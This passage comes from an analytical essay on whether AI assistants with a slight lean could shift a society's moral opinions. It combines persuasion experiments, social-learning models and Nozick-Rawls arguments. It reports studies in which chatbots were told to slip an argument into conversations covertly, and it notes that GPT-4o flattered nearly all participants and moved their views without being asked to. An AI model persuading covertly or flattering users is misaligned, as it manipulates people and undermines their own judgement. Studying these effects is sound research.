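These results give values for a and e, at least over eight weeks. In 40% of the stealth group, the chatbot never mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to create more openings. The stealth instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points and shifted those people's opinions by an estimated 0.068 SD. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly the overall effect. The stealth chatbot therefore failed to reach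 many people and hardly moved those it did reach. A typical stealth conversation had about 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

The low reach may be misleading for the invented country. The stealth chatbot had to wait for an opening, whereas the woman raised the question about her father herself. Contested topics are rare in ordinary use. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%. But someone who has ten conversations a week has more than 500 a year. If topics arose at random, abortion would come up at least once a year for almost a fifth of such users, and immigration for more than three quarters. The same few people probably raise a topic repeatedly, which would make the true figures lower. The figures also apply only to regular users. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which about a quarter of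 American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI daily. It is therefore generous to assume that half a population is reached each year on one moral question, though perhaps not absurd for a question that most families eventually face.

Velez and colleagues' results can't provide a value for b, because their chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. It pushed 903 people away from basic income and 519 towards it, and across a society many of those pushes would cancel. An assistant with an unintended lean pushes everyone the same way, but less deliberately, since nobody has told it to change the user's mind.

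*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on an unintended lean. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then recorded their own views with no AI involved, while the rest talked aloud with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for about ten minutes. In two of the groups that talked with the model, the researchers gave it a position to maintain but did not tell it to persuade anyone. In the third, the model had no assigned position, and participants' views still moved in a feminist direction. Both assigned positions shifted opinion in the expected direction, and the feminist one shifted it further, perhaps because it matched the model's own tendency.

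The shift produced by the model when it had no assigned position corresponds to e × b for people who discuss a topic at length. This evidence comes from one model and one topic, and participants answered right after the conversation. The model flattered nearly everyone, which affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with opinion change. Users' satisfaction would therefore be a poor guide to whether an assistant is changing their views.

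Chatbots can also shift people's moral judgements when researchers instruct them to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. For the other four, it chatted about harmless topics such as cats and dogs.

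Among the 47 people who later returned, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98. A smaller group of 26 had also started with some ratings below 5, and those rose from 3.19 to 4.44. The paper reports immediate effects of 0.74 to 1.58 in Cohen's d, which measures change in standard deviations (SD). These effects look huge partly because participants' average ratings started close together, which made the SD small. In a pilot for the same eight acts, the SD was 2.0 to 2.8 points. Measured against that wider spread, the chatbot's effect was about 0.2 SD towards leniency and 0.5 SD towards strictness, which is still large for a five-minute chat. The comparison also mixes persuasion with the effect of thinking about the act for five more minutes, since participants in the control chats talked about pets.

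Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from fixed moral rules or from overall consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 SD in how much they relied on consequences. The discussions were intensive and each chatbot kept to the same approach throughout, so these effects are closer to an upper limit for e than to a likely value.

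People's opinions may also shift without any discussion of the issue. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which an assistant offered biased suggestions as they wrote, and their stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Teng and colleagues add that warning people about the bias beforehand did not prevent the effect. If so, any count of the people influenced would have to include those who only wanted help writing an email.

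A change in what people say may not lead to a matching change in what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults in two experiments with real petitions. In the second, persuasive conversations raised support for the petitions by 0.15 SD and the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An assistant could therefore change how many people take in their parents without changing public opinion, and the formula would not capture that change in behavior.

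### How long the effects last

There is less evidence on r. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. Their weekly surveys during the treatment showed no build-up, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. This counts against steady accumulation but doesn't rule it out, because the margins of error were wide enough to allow for a slow rise to 0.034 SD. There is a better reason to doubt that repeated brief mentions add up. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings met the persuasive argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet their opinions shifted no more.

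The effect also seems to fade quickly. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 SD. It was 0.087 SD with a one-week window and 0.068 SD for everyone. The researchers did this analysis afterwards and sorted people by their own behaviour, so it is only suggestive. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

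The moral studies followed people for two weeks. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the gap between groups shrank from 0.90 to 0.53 SD for reliance on rules and from 0.98 to 0.73 SD for reliance on consequences. Teng and colleagues report in their abstract that their effects grew to a Cohen's d of between 1.04 and 2.07, though the body of the paper gives the upper figure as 2.27. But the ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up. High ratings in the control condition also fell during those two weeks, probably because unusually high first ratings tend to come down when people answer again. The chatbot may therefore explain less of the change at follow-up, even though the persuaded ratings stayed about the same.

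The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Thousands of people in Britain discussed policy questions with a chatbot or with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The chatbot had instructions to persuade by supplying information, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again five to ten months later, in most cases after about ten. The chatbot's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

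If people keep roughly 14% of a shift in opinion after a year, the total shift levels off only about 16% above the first year's effect, however many years the influence continues. The 14% is imprecise, since the uncertainty in the later measurement alone allows anything from 3% to 26%, but even 26% is far below the 90% that produced a 6-point shift.

But r may not be constant. If people always lost 40% of an effect every three weeks, as in the social media test, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The two studies differed in topic and method, but together their results suggest that people lose most of an effect quickly and the rest slowly. If some of each effect never fades, the total shift keeps growing. For example, if 14% of each year's 0.015 SD shift were permanent, the permanent part would add up to about 0.1 SD over fifty years.

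Moral views may also last longer than opinions on policy, because people act on them. A daughter who decides not to take her father in has a reason to keep believing she was right, but nobody in these experiments had to live with the conclusion. Nothing renewed the chatbot's argument for the participants afterward, whereas a user of the invented assistant would meet the same lean whenever she returned to the subject. The formula counts that renewal as a new year's contact, but if reminders also preserve what remains of earlier shifts, r would be higher than a follow-up of a single conversation can show.

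### What a clear majority would take

If a clear majority means 60%, opinion would have to move by about 0.25 SD from an even split. If the assistant reaches six of the country's ten million adults each year, the necessary value of e × b depends heavily on r. It is 0.04 SD when r is 0.9, 0.21 SD when r is 0.5, and 0.36 SD when r is 0.14. In the last case, the assistant would have to move every user each year as far as the open attempt at persuasion moved people in the basic income experiment, which a slight lean could hardly do.

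The next table shows, in percentage points, where the shift would level off if assistants reached half the population each year and all leaned the same way. An effect of 0.07 SD is about the size of the stealth chatbot's effect on people who heard its argument, and 0.15 SD is how much persuasive conversations raised support for the petitions in the second petition experiment.

| Effect on each person reached | r = 0.14 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
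|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 SD | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.07 SD | 1.6 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| 0.15 SD | 3.5 | 6.0 | 27.3 |

The left-hand column uses the only retention figure measured over most of a year, and none of its entries exceeds 4 points. On present evidence, a slight lean is therefore more likely to shift opinion in the invented country by one or a few points than to produce the new majority, unless the people it persuades go on to persuade others. South Koreans' agreement that children should support their parents has fallen since 2007 by almost 0.9 SD on the same conversion, about six times the 0.15 SD in the worked example with r at 0.9. Most of that fall came before chat assistants.

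Even so, one percentage point is 100,000 adults. In an evenly split country, a shift that size could decide a referendum on funding home care, although the size of the shift does not settle whether it was wrong.

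## How sound individual reasoning can mislead a society

A society can do badly when everyone trusts the same reliable adviser, even if each person has good reason to. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied this problem in simple models. Most of these models assume that a question has a right answer and are used to study how often a group finds it. To apply them to the invented country, we can suppose for now that there is a correct answer about whether children owe their parents care at home.

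### Many judges and one source

Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first such result in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. If the members judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

The group does better than its members because their errors tend to cancel. If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right when all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of about 65%. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if all 101 follow one source that is right 60% of the time, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

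Partial copying causes much of the same loss of accuracy. If each of the 101 has a one-in-five chance of copying the source and otherwise judges alone, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With a one-in-three chance, the figure is 61%. In a society of millions, accuracy drops abruptly as copying increases. When the source is wrong, only those who judge for themselves and judge correctly get the answer right. If c is the share who copy, that group is 0.6 × (1 − c) of the population, which falls below half once c passes one sixth. Beyond that point, the majority is wrong whenever the source is.

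Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time and a person thinking alone is right 60% of the time. Anyone who wants to be right then has a good reason to copy the assistant. If all 101 judges do so, each becomes more reliable by 20 percentage points, but the majority's reliability drops from 98% to 80%.

A slight lean is much weaker than copying, but in the invented country, which is evenly split, a lean that moves one person in a hundred decides which side has the majority. On Condorcet's assumptions, the even split means that its people are doing no better than coin tosses, because ten million independent judges who were each right 60% of the time would split 60–40. The majority is therefore right only if the lean happens to favour the correct answer. If each person did have a 60% chance of being right, a lean that lowered it to 58% would still leave a majority of millions almost certainly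 right.

Condorcet's assumption of independence is also hard to satisfy. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, point out that people who never influence one another may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts, which makes their errors coincide. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prefer a version of the theorem in which judgements are independent only after accounting for these shared circumstances, and in which the circumstances help people at least as often as they mislead them. Larger groups still do better in this version, but their reliability levels off at the chance that the shared circumstances point people the right way, plus half the chance that they point neither way. An AI assistant that millions consult is one of those circumstances, even for users who have never met. Consulting several assistants may not help much either, since *Nine Judges,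 Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

Discussion makes people's judgements more alike, but Dietrich and Spiekermann expect it usually to make each person more reliable too, because people learn what others know. *Value of independence between experts* argues that no purely formal proof can show that more autonomous experts are more reliable. It supports autonomy instead on the grounds that a group combining a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis. An assistant that supplied new considerations, which users then weighed in their different ways, could therefore improve the country's judgement. The danger is greater if users mostly adopt its conclusion or its sense of what matters.

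### Cascades

People may also copy one another without a common adviser. In an informational cascade, a person who has seen what others did does best to follow them, whatever her own evidence suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people can start a cascade almost immediately.

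The model applies to a street where families decide, one after another, whether to take in an ageing parent or choose a care home. At first, each option is equally likely to be the right one for everyone. Each family has some private evidence, perhaps the memory of a grandmother's last years, which points to the right choice 60% of the time. Families can see what earlier families chose but not why.

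1. The first family has only its own evidence, so it follows it. Suppose it chooses a care home.
2. The second family can work out what the first family's evidence was. If its own evidence agrees, it also chooses a care home. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose it chooses a care home too.
3. The third family's own evidence favours taking the parent in. But the first family's evidence certainly favoured a care home, and the second family's probably did. The odds that a care home is right are still 8 to 7, or about 53%, so the third family ignores its own evidence.
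4. The fourth family knows that the third would have chosen a care home either way, so it learns nothing from that choice. It is in the same position as the third family and does the same, as does every family after it.

After two families, there is a 48% chance that a cascade towards the right choice has begun and a 28% chance of one towards the wrong choice. Otherwise the first two families have chosen differently, and the third is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten families is below 0.1%. In the long run about 63% of cascades are right and 37% are wrong, so a street of a thousand families does little better than one family on its own. Their combined evidence would have made the answer almost certain, but after the first few choices the families' decisions no longer reveal it.

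Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a society in which people see one another's evidence as well as their choices. In that society, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes people's minds. The assistant in the invented country gives its users reasons, so a conversation with it is not itself a step in a cascade. But the woman's neighbours may see only that her father moved into a care home. If four families on the street make that choice after asking the same assistant, a fifth may treat their choices as four separate judgements, though they largely reflect one.

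In the same model, making the first person to decide slightly more reliable can even leave later people worse off. If she is a little more reliable than the others, the second person defers to her, and so does everyone else. If she is a little less reliable, the second person trusts his own evidence, and the third can learn from both of them. When everyone's evidence is right about 60% of the time, the third person is right about 65% of the time if the first is slightly less reliable than the others, but only about 60% if she is slightly more reliable.

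Cascades are easy to break, however, because they rest on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal weaker than one person's private evidence can end a cascade that millions have joined. In their example with evidence that is right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade after a thousand people rises from 81% with no public information to 98% with an average of ten public signals. If people in a country changed their minds through a cascade, they might therefore correct a mistake quickly, provided that new evidence reaches them without passing through the same adviser.

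### One voice among ten million

Opinions also spread through talk, which *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) models as repeated averaging. Each person starts with an independent estimate of the truth, with some error but no bias in either direction. In every round, she replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and those of the people she listens to. She always uses the same weights and makes no allowance for hearing the same information twice. Under mild conditions on who listens to whom, everyone eventually holds the same opinion.

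That consensus is a weighted average of people's initial opinions. A person's weight in it is her influence, and these influences add up to 1. Her influence is the sum of the weights that members of the society give her, each multiplied by that member's own influence. People therefore gain influence when influential people listen to them.

Golub and Jackson call a society wise if its consensus approaches the truth as the population grows. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. Suppose one member keeps an influence of one half. As the population grows, other people's errors may cancel out, but half of that member's initial error remains in the consensus.

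One of their examples has a leader to whom everyone listens, and an assistant can take the leader's place. Everyone gives the assistant weight α. The assistant gives the public as a whole weight β, perhaps because its developer retrains it on what people write, and keeps 1 − β for its previous position. If s is the assistant's influence, everyone else's influence adds up to 1 − s, and the rule for influence gives

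s = (1 − β)s + α(1 − s), so s = α/(α + β).

The assistant's share of influence does not depend on the size of the population. If α and β are both 5%, the assistant has half of all the influence, as much as ten million citizens together. How people divide the other 95% of their attention between their own views and other people's does not matter either, because the calculation uses only the weight each person gives the assistant.

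The next table varies the two weights. Its last column shows how many rounds it takes to halve the gap between the assistant's position and average public opinion if people listen only to themselves and the assistant. In that case, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − α − β.

| Weight people give the assistant (α) | Weight it gives the public (β) | Its share of influence | Rounds to halve the gap |
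|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 346 |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 11 |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 11 |
| 5% | 0 | 100% | 14 |

Influence depends on the ratio between the weight people give an assistant's views and the weight it gives theirs. People who barely listen to an assistant can still end up where it leads them if it listens to them even less, although this may take too long to matter. If each side gives the other's views a weight of 0.1% and a round is a year, the gap between them takes more than three centuries to halve.

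A large share of influence does not turn a slight lean into a strong one, but it can spread that lean to everyone. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (no duty) to 1 (a clear duty), the public starts at an average of 0.50 and the assistant at 0.46. If each has half the influence, everyone ends up at 0.48, halfway to the assistant's position. The average has moved by only 0.02, but everyone would now answer no to a yes-or-no survey, whereas the public was evenly split before.

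Real societies don't reach complete agreement, and the persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that people drift back towards their old views, which nobody in this model does. The 50% figure therefore shows how influence depends on the two weights and is not a forecast. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that listening to more people can hurt. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), participants made guesses in turn, in 130 dense networks and 130 sparse ones. The last fifth of participants in the sparse networks guessed correctly 12.6% more often than people who saw nobody else's guesses. In the dense networks, where participants saw more of one another's guesses and their information overlapped more, the gain was 5.7%.

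Golub and Jackson allow that concentrated attention may do no harm if the people who receive it know far more than everyone else. A defender of the assistant could argue that it does know far more, since it has learned from the writings of millions. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI system of roughly this kind, which has no information of its own and repeatedly averages people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the system updates slowly, its designers can choose training weights that improve learning across many societies. If it updates too quickly, almost no choice of weights does so, because the system keeps learning from beliefs it has already shaped. Systems that serve one community or topic do better, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

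This complicates the worked example. Retraining the assistant on public opinion and having several assistants are both only partial remedies. Retraining raises β, which reduces the assistant's influence, but much of the public's opinion may by then have come from the assistant, and some groups write far more than others. As for having several assistants, Golub and Jackson prove that a society cannot be wise if, as the population grows, everyone else keeps giving at least a minimum weight to some group of limited size, and ten companies are such a group.

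The averaging model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes everyone starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) describes networks where only a few people start with information and the final consensus can reflect just one person's signal. Most families already have some view about ageing parents, but an assistant's first answer could count for much more on a moral question that few people had considered before asking it.

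### Good methods, alone and together

In *The Independence Thesis*, the philosophers Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) asked more generally whether good individual reasoning makes for good group reasoning. Their thesis is that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. In their model, scientists repeatedly choose which of several theories to test, and they see their own results and those of their closest colleagues. A method of choosing succeeds if the chance of testing the best theory approaches certainty in the long run.

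Suppose a scientist usually tests whichever theory has done best so far, but in round n picks one at random with probability 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she keeps retrying the other theories and, working alone, eventually finds the best one. It seems reasonable for her to experiment less when she has more evidence from colleagues, so suppose the probability of a random pick becomes 1/n^k when she sees the results of k scientists, including herself. This changes nothing when she works alone, but with k = 3 the sum is 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, or about 1.2, so she can expect to make only about one random pick in her whole career. If her colleagues use the same method, a run of bad luck may lead them all to abandon the best theory and never return to it.

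The second half of the thesis depends on stubbornness. Suppose each scientist has a favourite theory, which she retests from time to time, and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. Alone, she may never give the best theory a fair trial. In a group where every theory has a supporter, somebody keeps testing the best one, and the results gradually spread. Likewise, a priest in the invented country who still defends the duty after most of his neighbours have abandoned it may seem unreasonable, but they can still hear the case for it from him. An assistant that won over everyone like him with honest arguments could make it harder for the country to discover that it had made a mistake.

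Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge caution about applying this second half to real groups. They argue that it is useful to see cascades in terms of epistemic cooperation (cooperation in finding things out). Someone who acts on her own evidence against the crowd may be more likely to be wrong, but she gives the people after her something to learn from. On this view, she may be helping others to her own disadvantage, and she need not be irrational.

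Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that if every member of a group uses a method that finds the best theory whatever the people around her do, the group finds it too. This gives some support to the acts-only position. But the result requires each person's method to work in every possible network of colleagues, and a single conversation could be honest and well reasoned while falling far short of that standard.

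### Whether the results need a moral truth

A family that tries living with an elderly father can see whether he is happier, but not whether it owed him a place in the home. The examples that made group judgement famous are easier to check. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, recount how around 800 people at an English fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Judgements about duty can't be checked against a measurement like this, so the 60% in the jury example is an assumption, and there is no agreed way to measure how often people in the invented country are right.

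The jury theorem requires a correct answer, but that answer can depend on human beings. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the theorem can apply if a society constructs its moral facts, provided it did so before the decision in question. An assistant makes that condition hard to meet. If children owe their parents whatever the country currently believes they owe, an assistant that changes people's opinions also changes the right answer, so the new majority cannot be mistaken. If the duty instead depends on what people had already settled, or on what they would accept after hearing every side, the majority can still be wrong.

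In some versions of the theorem, each person has her own correct answer. The woman who asked about her father, for example, might misjudge what her own values require. If most people judge this correctly more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority will tend to choose what is right for most people by their own standards. A sceptic about universal moral truth can accept this, and also that an assistant might lead millions of people to misread their values in the same direction. A more thorough sceptic, who thinks that moral judgements express feelings and cannot be mistaken, would deny that any of these versions apply to morality.

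Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' theorems rest on a similar assumption, that some theories produce better results than others. A sceptic could judge results by how well families say they are doing instead of by the truth about the duty. The theorems would then concern which living arrangements work, but a family might still owe its father a place at home even if a care home worked better.

In the cascade model, 37% of cascades can be called wrong only if there is a right answer. But if people treat one another's choices as evidence, a crowd's behaviour can rest on the evidence of two or three people whether or not there is a moral truth. A sceptic about moral truth can therefore reject the argument that so many people could not all have reached the same view by accident, because most of them may not have reached it independently.

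Golub and Jackson's formula for influence does not depend on there being moral truths. Truth enters their account only when they ask whether a society is wise, and they note that the "beliefs" in the model could equally be behaviour that people adjust to fit in with their neighbours. Someone who thinks that no view about ageing parents is right or wrong can therefore accept that, under the model's assumptions, a single company's product could supply half of what a country ends up thinking about them. She cannot object that the product led people into error, so any objection she has must be to one company having that much influence.

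## Whether fair steps guarantee a fair result

If half of the opinions people in a country hold about ageing parents came from one company's product, many people would feel that something had gone wrong. A defender of the acts-only position would reply that the company had wronged no one, because it took nothing and citizens freely gave it their attention in honest conversations. Philosophers have developed this reply most fully in a debate about property.

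### Nozick's principle

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether someone justly owns a thing depends on how she came to have it. "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just," he wrote. He compared just steps to valid rules of inference, which never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, however many times they are applied. In the same way, Nozick thought, gifts and voluntary sales never turn a just distribution of property into an unjust one.

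He also saw that the comparison fails because justice in property depends on the steps people actually took. A conclusion that follows from true premises is true even if someone reached it by guessing, but a thief doesn't own his loot just because his victims could have given it to him. An acts-only defender therefore can't excuse a campaign of lies by showing that honest arguments would have produced the same majority.

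In Nozick's best-known example, a society adopts whatever distribution of wealth you think is just, and then a million fans each pay the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. He ends up $250,000 richer, and the distribution no longer fits the pattern you chose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, anyone who calls the new distribution unjust has to explain how the injustice arose, since everyone began with a just share and nobody did anything unfair with it. They also have to explain in what sense the money belonged to the fans if the fans were not free to spend it on basketball. The philosopher Hillel Steiner joked that theories that require wealth to fit a pattern "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

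Nozick also held that a whole distribution is just insofar as each person's holdings are. This is a separate claim about how legitimacy adds up across people, not how it passes from one moment to the next. It matters a great deal in the invented country because the assistant's users mostly changed their minds in parallel, each in her own conversation, whereas property often passes through many hands in turn.

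### The case for judging only the acts

The same reasoning applies to moral persuasion. Suppose that a society's moral views start out legitimate and change only when someone changes her mind for reasons she could weigh. On the preservation principle, the society's views remain legitimate, whichever way they move. Anyone who disagrees should be able to identify someone who has grounds for complaint.

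It is hard to find a person who was wronged. The woman who asked about her father heard both sides and can still answer the arguments. Her neighbour still believes in the duty, and nobody has tried to trick him out of it. The old man who never used the assistant has lost his neighbours' agreement, but he never had a right to it, and Nozick would ask how a conversation between two other parties could give him one. Nor could the society itself be wronged, on Nozick's view, because he held that there are only individual people and no social entity with a good of its own.

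Nozick's complaint about patterns is even stronger for opinions than for money. Suppose the country decided that opinion on every contested moral question should stay within five points of an even split. Honest conversations would soon upset this pattern, just as the fans upset the distribution of money. To restore it, officials would have to talk people out of views they held for good reasons, only because too many others shared them. Nozick thought that redistributing people's earnings amounted to claiming part-ownership of those people, and that description would fit a state that redistributed their convictions much better.

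A large shift towards one side is not suspicious in itself. Opponents of slavery pushed whole societies in one direction and repeated much the same arguments to audience after audience. Hardly anyone now thinks they needed permission for the total effect.

A careful defender of the principle that fair steps guarantee a fair result still has to qualify it. One reason is an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a rolling pin rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, and the second kitchen's owner innocently mistakes it for the one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet the pin still belongs to the first household. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Nozick's behalf that a just step has to be something like an informed and voluntary transfer, not merely a step without injustice.

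The same goes for changes of mind. A test for manipulation can show at most that the assistant did the user no wrong. But someone may drift towards a view because a writing assistant keeps finishing her sentences that way. Perhaps nobody has wronged her, but she hasn't weighed any reasons, and her new opinion is like the rolling pin. Someone who assesses only single acts should therefore require that people changed their minds by considering reasons, which is harder to establish than that nobody tricked them.

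The principle also needs a legitimate starting point. Nozick accepted that the history of existing property includes theft, enslavement and fraud, and the invented country's old moral views may have unfair origins too. Some people may have learned the duty to their parents from threats of damnation, and some families may have taught it only to their daughters. If so, the preservation principle can't establish whether the new majority is legitimate or illegitimate. Nozick's remedy for past injustice in property was to compensate the people it had left worse off, but there is no obvious equivalent for opinions. Someone would have to work out what people would have believed without the threats and then steer them towards it, which is the kind of interference that the acts-only defender wanted to avoid.

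Nozick allowed that people can have a complaint even when everyone acquired their property justly, if other people's acquisitions leave them worse off than they would have been had nobody taken natural resources into private ownership. In one of his examples, every water hole in a desert dries up except one. The owner did nothing to cause this, but he may no longer charge whatever he likes. An assistant could likewise become a country's only serious adviser because the others closed for lack of interest. Nozick believed that free markets easily avoid leaving people worse off in this way, and a developer could make a similar claim about advice, since most users probably hear more arguments from the assistant than they would have heard from a priest and a relative. Still, the example shows that even Nozick thought a change in circumstances can limit what someone may do with property he fairly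 acquired.

### How fair agreements can stop being fair

John Rawls, Nozick's colleague at Harvard, made such changes in the surroundings central to his account of justice. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), he argued that a theory of justice should start with a society's basic structure, meaning the way its major institutions fit together. These include the constitution, the forms of property, the economy and the family. One of his reasons was that rules for individual agreements cannot keep those agreements fair over time. His argument runs roughly as follows:

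1. An agreement is free and fair only under certain background conditions. For example, no group can be so rich that others lack a fair chance in life or a real say in politics.
2. Over a long period, many separate agreements, each apparently fair, are likely to concentrate wealth in a few hands.
3. Such a concentration undermines the background conditions.
4. Rules for single agreements, such as the law of contract, cannot prevent this, because the damage comes from the agreements taken together and the people making them can't foresee it.
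5. People can therefore go on following the same rules after their agreements have stopped being free and fair.
6. So a just society also needs rules for its institutions, such as taxes on inheritance and fair access to education, that keep the background conditions in place.

Rawls's later illustration also comes from basketball. In the professional league, the weakest teams of one season get first pick of new players for the next. The champions did nothing wrong by winning, but a league without this rule might end up with few close games.

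Rawls can accept that just steps from a just situation lead to a just result. He can say that after a while the steps were no longer just. He rejects the assumption that anyone can recognise a just step by examining it on its own. Two sales with the same price and contract may not be equally just, because one seller had no real alternative.

This also gives Rawls an answer to the Chamberlain example. On his view, taxes and other rules apply to everyone and people know about them in advance, so Chamberlain never had a right to the whole $250,000. Officials don't need to correct the distribution after every game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick could reply that people's needs and opportunities change unpredictably, so the rules would have to as well. That is a fair point, but revising general rules from time to time interferes much less than restoring a pattern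 every week. Similarly, someone who worries about a society's moral views can want the country to look after the conditions in which people form their opinions without wanting it to aim at any particular split between them.

Nozick and Rawls disagree mainly over what makes an agreement free. Nozick holds that a person with few options still chooses voluntarily as long as the people who limited her options had a right to act as they did. In his example, everyone in a group pairs off and marries until the last two can only marry each other. If they marry, they do so voluntarily, even though each would have preferred somebody else. On this view, later dealings are still free when earlier fair dealings have left people with poor options.

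Sinclair, in *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014), distinguishes two ways to understand Rawls's criticism. It could be internal, showing that people who share Nozick's values should want the background conditions for the sake of those values, or external, claiming that Nozick misunderstands freedom and fairness. Sinclair thinks Rawls intended the external criticism. If so, a follower of Nozick can reject Rawls's idea of freedom, and the argument about property may remain unresolved.

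### The same argument about persuasion

The argument can be rebuilt for moral persuasion:

1. On the acts-only defender's own account, a change of mind is legitimate only if the person could weigh the reasons for it.
2. To weigh reasons well enough, people need some sources that don't depend on the persuader, and some practice in judging for themselves.
3. When most people rely on one adviser, other sources lose their audience and people get less practice.
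4. A transcript does not show this loss, because an honest answer reads the same whether or not the listener could have checked it.
5. A society can therefore go on having conversations that pass every test of what the adviser said after many of its members have lost the ability to weigh what they hear.

This criticism is harder to answer than the version about property because it relies on the acts-only defender's own standard. Nozick could say that a person with one option left still chooses voluntarily. The acts-only defender also requires that people change their minds for reasons they can weigh, and this depends on what they are able to do. Suppose the woman's sister, priest and neighbours have all stopped thinking about the duty, as each was entitled to do. She still consults the assistant voluntarily, but if it leaves out an important consideration, nobody around her is likely to mention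 it.

The claim also differs from the results about juries and networks, which concern how a shared source can make a group less accurate. Someone could lose the ability to weigh moral reasons while relying on an adviser that is usually right. Most of her views would then be correct, but she would be unable to defend them or fix the ones that were wrong.

The argument depends most on its third premise, and there is little evidence for it. The persuasion experiments described earlier exposed people to a chatbot for weeks at most and mainly measured their opinions. They can't show whether a decade of use would close off other sources of advice or weaken people's judgement. The opposite could happen. A man whose only moral adviser used to be his father might first hear an opposing view from the assistant, and someone who argues with it every evening might get better at arguing. The effect probably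 depends on whether people use the assistant to start thinking about a question or to settle it.

The second premise is vague about how much independence people need. Nobody checks everything, and people have always formed moral views in villages with one church or families with one dominant parent. A standard that made all of those views illegitimate would rule out most moral views in history. The argument is more plausible as a claim about degree, on which a person has a stronger complaint the fewer chances she has to check what she hears.

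Timing also limits the complaint. Suppose the country moves from an even split to 60% against the duty, a net change of one million people, and other sources begin to fade only after the first 400,000. By then, 54% already reject the duty, for reasons they could weigh. Later changes can't make the conversations those people had illegitimate. They may still affect how far those people's opinions count as settled, since people who would once have reconsidered no longer meet anyone who gives them a reason to.

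Sinclair distinguishes two ways in which rules about the background might take priority over rules about individual dealings. They might override the other rules when the two conflict, or they might help determine what a fair dealing is. For persuasion, the second seems right. When the woman has nobody else to ask, her conversation itself becomes less legitimate, even though the assistant's words are the same as before. It is therefore not a fully legitimate conversation that society must override for the common good.

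### Harm without a wrongdoer

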